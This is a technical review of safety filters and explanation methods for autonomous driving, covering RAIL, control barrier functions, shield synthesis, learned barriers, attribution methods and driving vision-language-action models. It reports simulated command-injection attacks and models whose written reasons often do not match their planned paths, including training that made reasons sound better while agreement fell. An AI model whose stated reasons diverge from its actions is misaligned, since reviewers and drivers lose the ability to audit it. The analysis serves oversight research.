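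The nominal action in the log may not be the command the policy sent. In one of the simulated attacks, the attacker changes the command after it leaves the policy and before it reaches the safety layer. The change can be as large as half the full steering range on one side, or about 10 degrees. If RAIL stores the command as it arrives at the safety layer, it will record the attacker's steering as the policy's proposal, and a reviewer may recommend retraining a policy that did not cause the error. The log would have to hold both the command the policy sent and the one the safety layer received, but Wasif and colleagues list only one.

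They also built the log for training, as a replay buffer, which stores past steps for the learning algorithm to draw examples from. It gives priority to risky steps and to steps where a human took over. Such buffers often have a fixed size and overwrite their oldest entries, and they do not state how long theirs keeps a step. The main simulations used 30,000 steps, which is only 50 minutes of driving at ten steps a second. A company that wanted to investigate a crash months later would need to copy the data into permanent storage or rely on a separate recorder of the kind vehicle regulations require.

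### A steering fault on an empty road

A reviewer also has to know what the software should have done when it did nothing. For example, the published description of RAIL is ambiguous about whether it would intervene if a fault pulled the steering to one side on an empty road.

Wasif and colleagues write that the path-mismatch cue is near zero for small tracking errors and near one for sustained faults. If a steering fault raises this cue to 1 while the other two cues are at zero, the score is exactly 0.30. RAIL intervenes only if the score exceeds 0.30, so it would not intervene in this case. The LiDAR cue has the same weight, so it cannot trigger an intervention on its own either. Only the time-to-collision cue can, once it is above 0.75.

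The printed formula gives a different result. A standard logistic function gives 0.5 when its input is zero, so a car following its path perfectly would have a path-mismatch cue of 0.5. A typical LiDAR reading would also give 0.5. Normal driving on an empty road would therefore score about 0.28, just under the threshold. A path-mismatch cue of 1 would raise the score to about 0.41, but RAIL would intervene well before the cue got that high, when the mismatch reached about 36 per cent of the largest feasible curvature.

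The reported averages fit the text better than the literal formula. Under the formula, path mismatch alone would keep the score at 0.15 or higher. RAIL's average score in the tests was 0.15, which would require the other two cues to stay near zero in traffic. A variant that Wasif and colleagues trained without a penalty for shielding averaged 0.12, which is impossible under the formula if the weights were the same. The code therefore probably shifts or rescales the logistic function in a way the paper doesn't show.

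That makes a steering fault alone more likely to fall just short of triggering RAIL. With the invented time scale, if path mismatch is 0.95 and an object ahead is 15 seconds away, the score is 0.299 and RAIL does not intervene. If the object is 11.5 seconds away, the score is 0.31 and RAIL intervenes. The response to a steering fault would then depend on traffic that has little to do with the fault. Equal weights of one third would let any cue cross the threshold alone, at 0.33. When Wasif and colleagues tried equal weights, the simulated car reached its goal in 81 per cent of tests instead of 85, and had about twice as many moments of uncomfortable acceleration.

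These interpretations are based on a published description of RAIL, and the code may behave differently. An auditor with the code could check in minutes by simulating a steering fault on an otherwise empty road. They can't tell from the paper alone whether RAIL's failure to act would be a malfunction or what its designers intended.

### When nobody takes over

After each intervention, RAIL checks whether a human takes over within a set period. If nobody does, the selector counts the shield as a success and gives it feedback of 1, minus a small penalty that grows with the size of the change. It then moves the shield's coefficients in the direction of the current cues, in proportion to the feedback, which makes the selector more likely to choose that shield when similar cues appear.

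Wasif and colleagues criticise earlier designs for treating takeovers as isolated events. RAIL also gives the steps where a human took over the highest priority when training the driving policy. An operator's intervention can therefore change later behaviour without anyone filing a report.

When an operator leaves an adjustment alone, the selector treats it as a success and learns from it. This is a problem because the operator may have left it alone for reasons other than its being right. They may have been looking elsewhere, noticed too late, or assumed that the software had information they lacked.

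The size of the effect depends on unpublished settings. For example, the brake bias in the first table of shields has a probability of 55.7 per cent. Suppose that it brakes unnecessarily and the operator does not intervene, that the penalty is 0.1, and that each update changes the coefficients by a tenth of the feedback times the cues. The shield's score then rises from 1.6 to 1.68. After ten such incidents with the same cues, the score is 2.41, and the probability of the unnecessary response has risen to 74 per cent because the operator did not intervene.

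A takeover does little to reverse this. As described, the feedback for a takeover is 0 minus the penalty, which is −0.1 in this example, compared with +0.9 for a success. It would take nine takeovers to undo the effect of one unnoticed mistake. The code may use a stronger negative signal, but Wasif and colleagues do not mention one.

The length of the waiting period is also unpublished. If it were half a second, a safety driver who needed a full second to react would always be too late to register an objection. A longer period would record more objections but make it harder to determine what the driver objected to, since two seconds contain twenty steps and possibly several different shields. Some takeovers are not objections, because a driver may just want to stop somewhere else.

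Read literally, the rule would count a collision as a success for the shield if no human took over beforehand, because the selector's feedback as described includes no collision penalty. The driving policy's own training does penalise collisions, so the system as a whole would not learn to seek them.

In one experiment, removing the penalty for shielding led RAIL to overuse its shields. Its average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 kilometres per hour and its success rate from 85 to 74 per cent. So the possibility of a takeover was not enough to keep the system from intervening too much. The penalty corrected this in simulation, but it depends on the size of a change, and a small change can still be wrong.

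This process has no obvious role for an incident reviewer. If a reviewer found a week later that the car had braked for a shadow, the correct response would be to change that step's feedback from success to failure and retrain. A company could add such a procedure, but Wasif and colleagues do not describe one.

### Results in simulation

The main tests took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads and traffic. RAIL reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in 85 per cent of tests. Its nearest rival, HAIM-DRL, which uses a human mentor during training, had the same success rate. RAIL had 0.75 safety violations per test, including lane departures, and HAIM-DRL had 0.76. This difference is not evidence that RAIL is safer in ordinary driving, because each method had only five training runs and HAIM-DRL's results varied much more. A human expert succeeded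 every time, with 0.03 violations. In CARLA, another simulator, RAIL succeeded in 41 per cent of tests and HAIM-DRL in 38 per cent, but RAIL had more violations, 12.38 against 11.25.

RAIL did considerably better than HAIM-DRL when attackers injected false commands. It collided or left the road in 34 per cent of attacked tests, compared with 65 per cent for HAIM-DRL, and operators took over in 37 per cent instead of 74. Because crashes also fell, the drop in takeovers suggests that there was less to correct, rather than that operators noticed less. The exact figures need some caution because HAIM-DRL's 65 per cent crash rate and its 62 per cent success rate in the same experiment add up to more than 100 per cent, although no test can count as both under the printed definitions. The two rates probably come from different sets of tests.

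A later version, *RAIL* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026), appeared in August 2026 at a symposium on vehicle security. It renames the score the "Intrusion Risk Index" but keeps the same three cues, the same way of combining them and the learned choice of shields. The abstract reports that RAIL reduces successful attacks by up to 48 per cent, which matches the fall from 65 to 34 per cent reported in January. The paper also claims "expert-level success", which the January results do not support if "expert" means the human driver.

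None of the January experiments tested the auditing claim. Wasif and colleagues measured how often humans took over, but did not show anyone a dominant cue, shield or blending weight and ask what the car had done or whether it was right. They list human-factors evaluation of transparency and workload as future work.

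## Adjustments built to state their own reasons

RAIL uses one calculation to decide whether to intervene and another to choose the shield, so its "dominant cue" can be the wrong explanation for the braking. Some other filters derive the adjustment from a written condition or an explicit model of the road, which lets an engineer find the reason in the calculation that produced the command. These filters are the best candidates for ensuring that the stated reason is the real one.

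### A margin that may only shrink so fast

A control barrier function is a formula for a safety margin *h*. Designers construct it so that *h* is zero or more in every situation they count as safe. A filter based on it limits how fast the margin may shrink:

*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*c* × *h*

Here *c* is a rate constant chosen by the engineers. The condition allows a large margin to shrink quickly but doesn't allow a margin of zero to shrink at all. A margin that starts at zero or above will never become negative, provided that the vehicle behaves as its model predicts and some available command always satisfies the condition. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind and demonstrated it in simulation on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They treat safety as a hard constraint and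 relax goals such as a set cruising speed when they conflict with it.

The filter projects the nominal action onto the set of commands that satisfy the condition, changing the action as little as possible. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies the same least-change principle to a human driver's commands.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 40 metres behind a car travelling at 15, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared. The margin is the gap minus the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds at its current speed, so it is 40 − 36 = 4 metres. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) uses the same 1.8-second headway, which matches the drivers' rule of keeping a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h.

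The gap is closing at 5 metres per second, and every extra metre per second of speed adds 1.8 metres to the required distance. For a command *u*, the margin changes at this rate:

*dh*/*dt* = (15 − 20) − 1.8*u* = −5 − 1.8*u*

With a rate constant of 0.5 per second, a margin of 4 metres may shrink at no more than 2 metres per second. The policy's command would shrink it at 5.9 metres per second. Solving −5 − 1.8*u* ≥ −2 for the acceleration *u* gives *u* ≤ −1.67, so the filter brakes at 1.67 metres per second squared.

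### The binding constraint as the reason

A constraint binds when the executed command is exactly at the limit the constraint sets. The filter's optimisation gives each constraint a number, called a multiplier, which is zero if the constraint is not limiting the command. Xu and colleagues derive the multiplier for the simplest filter, which finds the smallest possible command under one constraint. In the car-following example, the multiplier for the headway constraint is about 1.2. If the log records this value, a reader can see what caused the braking without a separate program to infer it.

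The same inequality shows what would have had to be different for the filter to leave the policy's command alone, if only one quantity changed at a time:

| Quantity | Actual value | Value at which the filter would have allowed +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 40 m | 47.8 m or more |
| Speed of the car ahead | 15 m/s | 18.9 m/s or more |
| The car's own speed | 20 m/s | 17.9 m/s or less |

A counterfactual explanation describes what the filter would have done in a slightly different situation. An engineer can test it by rerunning the filter on that situation. An explanation such as "Braked for the car ahead; would not have braked at 48 metres" can also help a safety driver anticipate the vehicle's behaviour on the next trip, which a risk score alone cannot do.

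How hard the car brakes depends partly on the filter's settings. With a rate constant of 1, the filter would have braked at only 0.56 metres per second squared and intervened only at gaps below 41.9 metres. With 0.25, it would have braked at 2.22 and intervened at any gap below 59.6 metres. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, by Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch (2025), makes such a parameter the main way to tune the filter. One end of its range gives late, abrupt corrections and the other gives early, gentle ones. A reviewer who asks why the car braked at exactly 1.67 needs to know that somebody set the constant to 0.5, and perhaps that they did so for comfort.

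### When several constraints apply

Real traffic imposes more than one constraint. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) combines several barriers so that the car satisfies all of them at once, and it assumes worst-case braking by the vehicles ahead. The reason for an adjustment can therefore be that the car in front might have braked hard, even if it did not.

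If the example also included a cyclist who alone required braking at 1.2 or harder, the car would still brake at 1.67 for the car ahead, and the cyclist's constraint would have a multiplier of zero. But the counterfactual about the gap would be wrong, because at 47.8 metres the filter would still have braked at 1.2. Producing a correct counterfactual requires rechecking every constraint, including those that did not bind.

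Two constraints can also bind at the same time when the filter adjusts both braking and steering. In an example with invented units, the policy proposes no braking or steering. The constraint for the car ahead requires at least 1.5 units of braking, and the constraint for a pedestrian at the kerb requires braking and steering that total at least 2. The smallest change that satisfies both is 1.5 units of braking and 0.5 of steering.

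| Constraints present | Braking | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead and pedestrian | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Car ahead only | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 1 | 1 |

The multipliers are 1 for the car ahead and 0.5 for the pedestrian. A display that showed only the largest multiplier would identify the car ahead, although the vehicle would not have steered without the pedestrian. Multipliers measure the effect of relaxing a constraint slightly, but a person who asks "why did it steer?" usually wants to know what would have happened without the obstacle. The filter can compute that too, but only by solving the problem again with each constraint removed in turn.

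Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint. If a truck close behind made it unsafe to brake harder than 1, the car could not also brake at the required 1.67. Engineers can let the filter breach both limits, with a penalty for each breach. With equal, heavy penalties on the squared breaches, the car would brake at about 1.33 and satisfy neither limit. The accurate reason for the command is then a compromise between penalties, and the log has to record how far the filter breached each constraint.

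The headway condition may also require more braking than the car can deliver. If the vehicle 40 metres ahead were stationary, the condition would require braking at 10 metres per second squared, more than most cars can manage. A car that brakes at 8 could not satisfy it, even though the car could stop from this speed in 25 metres and avoid the crash. Ames and colleagues therefore take braking limits into account when they design the barrier. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) simulates cruise control with three barriers and finds that whether a solution exists depends heavily on the chosen parameters. It proposes adapting them while the vehicle drives. That can keep the filter working, but a reviewer then needs the values that applied at each step.

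### Shields computed from a model

A barrier function needs a formula for the margin, and the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes such functions as difficult to construct for nonlinear systems. Shield synthesis avoids the formula because a computer works out the safe actions from a model. For the model, engineers list the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. They also supply a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "the car never reaches an unsafe position within 30 steps".

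The software then calculates the risk of each action in each state. This is the probability of breaking the rule within a set number of steps *n* if the vehicle takes the action and afterwards always takes the safest one available:

risk(*s*, *a*, *n*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × risk(*s*′, *n* − 1)

The sum runs over every state *s*′ that could come next, and risk(*s*′, *n* − 1) is the lowest risk achievable from that state. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Because the calculation covers every state in the model, its guarantee is mathematical, as long as the model is right.

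The result is usually a lookup table with the permitted actions for each state. A reviewer can find the row for a given moment and see that the shield permitted braking and blocked acceleration, but the row doesn't give the reason. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that such shields are almost as hard to understand as the neural networks they supervise. A proof of correctness doesn't make them easier to understand, because it only shows that the table follows from the model and the rule.

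### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues sort the states into four classes by risk:

| Class | Risk | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the threshold | Every action |
| Critical | Some actions exceed the threshold | Only those within it |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds the threshold, but the car has not yet broken the rule | Only the least risky action |
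| Unsafe | The car has already broken the rule | Nothing |

A real car in the last class still has to do something, so it would need a fallback outside the shield.

The explanations use decision trees, in which a reader answers yes-or-no questions and follows the branches to a result. In the paper's introductory example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The Level 1 tree shows that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The Level 2 tree shows that only braking is permitted because the distance is less than 5 metres, and that above 5 metres, keeping speed would also have been safe. Level 3 shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be at position 5 in the next step, and from there even braking would lead to a collision within two more steps.

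When outcomes depend on chance, Level 3 collects the most probable sequences that end badly until their combined probability exceeds the accepted risk. In one test, an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, and the accepted risk is 7.5 per cent. The shield forbids a move north from one square, and the explanation lists sequences with a combined 8 per cent chance of ending in a hole. This proves that the move is too risky, but the full risk may be higher because the collection stops once the total exceeds the accepted risk.

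Rieder and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated highway where the car had to keep 20 metres from other vehicles. They counted table entries and tree nodes, meaning the questions and results in a tree:

| Scenario | Lookup table | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
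| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

For the largest case, the paper's appendix instead gives slightly under 70 nodes for Level 1 and 36 for Level 2, but the comparison remains much the same. Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree of any kind. Splitting the tree into levels helps a good deal when the car can change speed, but hardly at all when it cannot. Some trees are also larger than the averages suggest, such as a Level 2 tree with 81 nodes in the two-lane case with variable speed.

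### Does a smaller tree explain more?

The number of nodes is the paper's only measure of how explainable a shield is. Rieder and colleagues did not test the trees on people, but they name a user study as future work.

Tree size is a reasonable proxy for the effort of learning the whole shield, but an operator who wants the reason for one decision reads only one path. A tree with 555 nodes and yes-or-no questions has 278 possible results, and if it were balanced, a reader would reach any of them in eight or nine questions. Balanced trees with 57 and 45 nodes would take about five questions each, or nine or ten together. Real trees are rarely balanced, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that using two levels may not shorten the path to a full answer. The advantage of two levels is that a reader can stop after Level 1 if they only need to know whether the situation was critical.

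The questions in the trees can also be hard to interpret. Many of the trees rely on quantities that the researchers defined by hand, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. One such quantity indicates whether the car is "next to" another vehicle. A car 15 metres behind a vehicle in the neighbouring lane can count as next to it, because the test checks whether the car will be inside the other vehicle's 20-metre safety zone after the next step. A remote assistant who took the words literally would look for a vehicle beside the car and not find one.

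Rieder and colleagues report that adding one more hand-made quantity would drastically shrink the largest Level 1 tree. This would move the complexity from the tree into the quantity's definition. The explanation would improve by node count, but an operator would still have to understand the definition.

### Faithful to the model, the sensors and the margin

Designers can fairly claim that these reasons are faithful by construction. In a barrier filter, the binding constraint is part of the calculation that sets the command. The claim is slightly weaker for the trees, because software derives them from an existing shield. But they reproduce the class and permitted actions of every state in the model without error, so their counterfactuals match the shield's behaviour. A different set of hand-made quantities could produce a different tree that is just as exact, so the wording of the reason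 is partly the designer's choice.

Both kinds of reason describe the road as the software perceived it. Suppose the radar reported a gap of 40 metres when the true gap was 60. At 60 metres, the filter would not have changed the policy's command. The log would still show a margin of 4 metres, a binding headway constraint and correct arithmetic, so the stated reason would accurately report a calculation based on the wrong gap. A reviewer can detect the error only by comparing the recorded gap with an independent source, such as the video.

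Delay causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the reading of 40 metres is 0.3 seconds old and the gap closes at 5 metres per second, the true gap is 38.5 metres and the condition requires braking at 2.08 instead of 1.67. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), extends shields to handle delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

The reasons also depend on the model of the vehicle and of other traffic. If a heavily loaded car delivers only 70 per cent of the braking that the filter commands, the margin in the example shrinks by 2.9 metres per second instead of 2. Xu and colleagues prove that under small disturbances the vehicle stays close to the safe set, although the margin can fall slightly below zero. A slightly negative margin in a log therefore does not prove that the software was faulty. In the fixed-speed highway scenarios, other vehicles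 never change speed, so explanations drawn from that model cannot include the possibility that the vehicle ahead will brake.

"Headway constraint" is a complete reason only for someone who knows the formula, because the choice of margin matters even when the sensors and the model are perfect. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) analyses car-following by distance, time headway and time to conflict, and obtains different safe settings for each. If the filter in the example required 4 seconds to conflict instead of a 1.8-second headway, the margin would be 40 metres minus four times the closing speed, or 20 metres. With the same rate constant, the filter would allow any acceleration up to 1.25 and leave the policy's 0.5 unchanged. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also uses 1.8 in its headway margin, but multiplies it by the square of the speed. As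 printed, that formula would require a gap of 720 metres at 20 metres per second.

Barrier functions also tend to be conservative. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* notes that they generally cover only part of the truly safe set. In the example, the car would take eight seconds to reach the one ahead if both kept their speed. The filter braked because the margin was shrinking faster than allowed. That explanation is faithful, but a reviewer would misread it by concluding that the car was about to crash.

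### When the margin is a neural network

Some hazards are hard to put into a formula. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, have a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, with only camera images and the arm's own position to go on. Their software compresses these observations into a "latent state", a long list of numbers that a network has learned to use as a summary. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a network learns a margin from the labels. A second network then estimates a safety value *Q* for each possible action *a* in latent state *z*. Apart from a small allowance for error, the filter permits an action if

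*Q*(*z*, *a*) ≥ *α* × *Q*(*z*, *a*ₛ)

where *a*ₛ is the action of a learned safety policy and *α* is a number below 1. The inequality has the same structure as the barrier condition for the car, and a log could record it just as easily.

But the reason it gives is much weaker. A reviewer might learn that an action scored 0.30 when the limit was 0.34. Unlike the 47.8 metres, neither number is something a person could look up or measure, and the inequality doesn't show whether the network responded to the tilt of the bag or to a reflection on the table.

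The values can also be poor. When the training labels only separated failure from success, the network learned a margin that was almost flat until it jumped at the boundary. In a simulated car, the resulting filter gave similarly high values to all the turns it compared. The second network also learned mainly from cautious behaviour, so it was poor at evaluating the actions that the ordinary policy was likely to propose, which are the ones a filter has to assess.

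Nakamura and colleagues improved both parts by penalising steep changes in the margin and adding the ordinary policy's behaviour to the training data. The simulated car avoided collision in 41 per cent of runs without a filter and in all 100 runs with the new one. The average change to a command was 45 per cent smaller with the new filter than under switching. In 60 trials with the real arm, the new filter prevented every spill, and the arm lifted the bag in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent under switching. These limited tests support the filter's performance but do not show whether anyone could explain a single adjustment. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter cannot offer formal safety guarantees because it relies on learned components.

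Their filter also only approximates the "smallest change". It samples up to 7,600 candidate actions, which takes about 10 milliseconds, and picks the passing candidate most similar to the policy's action. Another random sample could lead to a different command, so a reviewer would need the candidates or the random seed, as well as the networks, to reproduce an adjustment exactly.

A learned constraint may mark a place as forbidden because nobody went there during training. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the expert's recorded paths stayed near an obstacle, and the system learned to treat the empty space further away as a violation too. The barrier trained from this constraint was still close to one trained with the true labels. On a road, though, "constraint violated" could mean "unlike the training data",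 and an operator would look for a hazard that wasn't there.

Wabersich and colleagues' learned filter gives an auditor more to check than Nakamura's does. They define an exact filter, then train an approximation for hardware that is too slow to run it. The formal guarantees apply only to the exact version, but a reviewer could calculate the exact margin afterwards and compare it with the one the vehicle used. Nakamura's filter has no exact version to compare with, because nobody wrote down a formula for spilling.

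### Braking before any constraint binds

A filter that always makes the smallest change can make larger changes necessary later. In the car-following example, it would allow the policy to accelerate at a gap of 50 metres and might have to brake firmly a few seconds afterwards. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a network to predict the total intervention still to come, measured by the squared changes to the commands. Their filter can alter a command that satisfies every barrier condition if the network predicts that a small change now will prevent larger ones later.

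They tested the new filter on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to fly past two fixed spheres. In one run, the first nominal action met the barrier condition, so an ordinary filter let it through. The network predicted that this would raise the cost of future interventions by 2.04. The new filter changed the command at a cost of 0.72, which lowered the predicted future cost by 0.70. Over the whole run, the new filter reduced the intervention cost from 218.0 to 93.6 and increased the smallest distance to an obstacle from 6 to 22 centimetres. Across 100 starting positions, the average cost fell by about half, and two more networks trained from different random starting values gave nearly the same result.

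The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so a bad prediction cannot remove the safety guarantee, provided that the model is accurate and a safe command exists. A bad prediction can still cause an unnecessary adjustment. Binding constraints cannot explain an adjustment like the drone's first one, because a neural network's forecast causes it while no barrier constraint binds and every barrier multiplier is zero.

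A single forecast is hard to verify. The network's predictions for the 100 starting positions differed from the costs calculated by an offline solver by 1.62 on average and 20.55 at worst. The 2.04 behind the drone's first adjustment is the difference between two such predictions. If each were off by 1.62 in opposite directions, the difference would be off by 3.24. Errors in neighbouring states probably largely cancel, but the published averages do not show by how much. An engineer can check the decision by simulating the flight with and without the early change, but this takes time and requires an accurate model. A safety driver would notice a car braking on a road where every written safety condition still held, but a log of only the barrier constraints would not include the reason.

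## Explanations produced after the decision

When a neural network causes an adjustment, as one did for the drone, there may be no written condition to look up. Engineers can still compute afterwards which inputs affected the network's output, alter the scene and rerun it, fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour, or have a language model state a reason. These methods work on almost any controller, including one already on the road. But each method addresses a different question about the braking, and an operator who confuses these questions can draw a false conclusion from a correct explanation.

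### Heat maps on the camera image

A saliency map colours the parts of an image to which the output was most sensitive. For every pixel, software computes the gradient, which measures how much the braking command would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. If the van is coloured, the operator learns that the command was sensitive to that part of the image, but not what about the van mattered, which could be its distance, speed or brake lights.

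The effect of a small change to the input is also a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Suppose a network commands the hardest braking the car allows, and would still do so if the pedestrian ahead were slightly fainter in the image. No slight change to any pixel alters the command, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the saliency map is blank, even though removing the pedestrian would have cancelled the braking.

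Attention maps show the weights that a network computes to set how much each image region contributes to its next stage of processing. Later stages can discard that information or mix it with information from other regions, so a region can have a large weight but little effect on the brakes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps, which should have changed substantially. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed and mostly traced the edges of objects. A map that passes this check depends on the trained network, but it may still not identify the cause of a particular command.

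### Dividing a braking command between two causes

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a command, software adds the factors to the scene one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much adding each factor changes the command.

A hypothetical network commands an acceleration of 0 with neither a pedestrian nor a wet road, −1 metre per second squared with only a pedestrian, −0.5 with only a wet road, and −3 with both. Adding the pedestrian first changes the command by −1. Adding the pedestrian after the wet road changes it by −2.5, from −0.5 to −3. The pedestrian's average contribution is therefore −1.75. The wet road contributes −0.5 when added first and −2 when added second, for an average of −1.25. The two averages add up to the full −3.

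| Change to the scene | Reduction in braking, from the Shapley values | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Dry the road | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Do both | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Suppose a reviewer finds that the "pedestrian" was a figure on a poster and wants to know how the car would have behaved without it. It would have braked at 0.5. A reviewer who subtracts the pedestrian's Shapley value of 1.75 from 3 gets 1.25 instead, and may wrongly report that the car brakes too hard on wet, empty roads. Shapley values suit other tasks, such as dividing the braking in thousands of events among its causes, because they always add up to the total. The effects of removing each factor add up to 4.5 here, although the command was 3.

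The method also requires someone to define what it means for a factor to be absent. Replacing the pedestrian with empty pavement can give different values from replacing them with a grey patch. The number of scenes also doubles with every factor. Because 20 factors would require more than a million scenes, software usually estimates the values from a sample.

Engineers can measure how well such numbers predict the controller. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a widely used measure called infidelity:

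infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The average depends on which alterations to the input engineers choose. If they remove only one factor at a time, the Shapley values in the example score 0.56, and the simple removal effects of −2.5 and −2 score a perfect 0. If they also test removing both factors, and weight all three alterations equally, the ranking reverses, with the Shapley values scoring 0.38 and the removal effects 0.75. The best possible pair is then −2 and −1.5, which scores 0.25 but gets all three predictions slightly wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as a conflict between fidelity to one situation and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. No pair of numbers can resolve the conflict in this example, because the wet road matters more when there is a pedestrian.

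A surrogate is a simpler model that engineers fit to the controller's inputs and outputs. It can help an operator predict the controller in general, which an explanation of one event cannot do. The best-fitting linear surrogate for the four cases is

*u* = 0.375 − 1.75 × pedestrian − 1.25 × wet road

where each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. It is never off by more than 0.375, but it predicts that the car will accelerate on a dry, empty road, which the network does not do. A close fit on average can hide an error in exactly the case under review. The decision trees that reproduce a shield's table exactly avoid this, but a surrogate for a network that processes camera images is almost always approximate.

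### Editing the recording

Counterfactual scenes, such as a replay with the van deleted, directly address the reviewer's question about the poster, but it is hard to make an edit that changes only one thing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, erased objects from up to four camera views at once. They chose an editing program that also removes shadows and reflections. Five people rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average, against 3.65 for the next best program. The researchers still had to discard some scenes, such as those where a car was gone but the red glare of its tail lights was still visible. A controller that keeps braking in such a scene may be reacting to the glare.

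An edited replay can test whether any kind of explanation is faithful, because changing the factor it cites should normally change the adjustment. Engineers also need a control edit, since a network can react to the editing itself. Suppose erasing a pedestrian changes braking by 2.5. If erasing an equally large patch of empty pavement changes it by only 0.1, the pedestrian mattered. If that edit also changes braking by 2.5, the test can't establish whether the pedestrian mattered.

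*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cautions that an explanation can be faithful even when the model did not use the intended evidence. A map that correctly shows a car braking for a shadow is faithful, and it helps an auditor find the error. In the paper's experiments on image models, training for more plausible explanations did not reliably make them more faithful, and one method made models less dependent on misleading shortcuts while making their explanations less faithful.

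### Putting the reason into words

Sentences are the most natural explanations for an operator to read, but also the easiest to get wrong. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguished explanations that draw on a controller's internal state from rationalisations, which justify its output however the controller arrived at it. Their driving network computed an attention map, and they trained a text generator to concentrate on the same image regions. This tied each sentence to the regions that the controller weighted, but the generator learned its reasons and wording from people who had watched recordings of human drivers and written down why each driver seemed to act.

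A sentence explaining a decision can also require information that the controller never used. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, point out that some newer systems judge an object's danger from its position relative to the car's path, so a car can brake for something it cannot identify. The driver still wants to know what the object was. If a language model examines the image and adds "mattress" to the explanation, it may have identified the object correctly, but the braking did not depend on what the object was.

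Newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, seem to avoid this problem because the same network writes the reason and plans the path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one from NVIDIA that reads camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason, and then uses that reason as one input to plan about six seconds of driving. The model needs 99 milliseconds in total, 70 of them to write 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the reason is ready before the car acts on the plan.

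The model learns to write reasons from explanations that others attached to recorded drives. To label clips automatically, NVIDIA gave a language model the two seconds of recording before each decision to find its causes, and the six seconds after it to establish what the driver did. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) likewise starts from the recorded action and looks for a reason that fits. The images also reach the planner directly, not only through the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that when the text and the path both come from the same visual features, the text can be coherent without having influenced the path.

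### Does the car do what it wrote?

NVIDIA tested one part of this by rewarding the model during training when its words and its path agreed. Software translated each planned path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compared them with the intention in the text. The reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports results for a small version with half a billion parameters:

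| Training | Grade for the text, out of 5 | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus a reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasons produced explanations that looked better but matched the driving less often. This is the most worrying result in the table for anyone who judges explanations by how sensible they sound. Adding a reward for agreement between the explanation and the driving fixed the mismatch, at least by the measure that training optimised.

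Outside researchers have found much less agreement between models' written reasoning and their planned paths. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected a thousand unusual scenarios, including road closures, accidents and night driving, and tested ten models on them. Depending on the model, the planned path omitted at least one action described in the text in 50 to 97 per cent of scenarios. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths, but they included every action in its text in only 14 per cent of scenarios. This criterion is strict because a single mismatch counts as failure, and on average 56 per cent of Alpamayo 2's individual actions did match. When text and path disagreed, the text usually described the better manoeuvre, so a reviewer who read only the text would approve a plan that the car had not followed.

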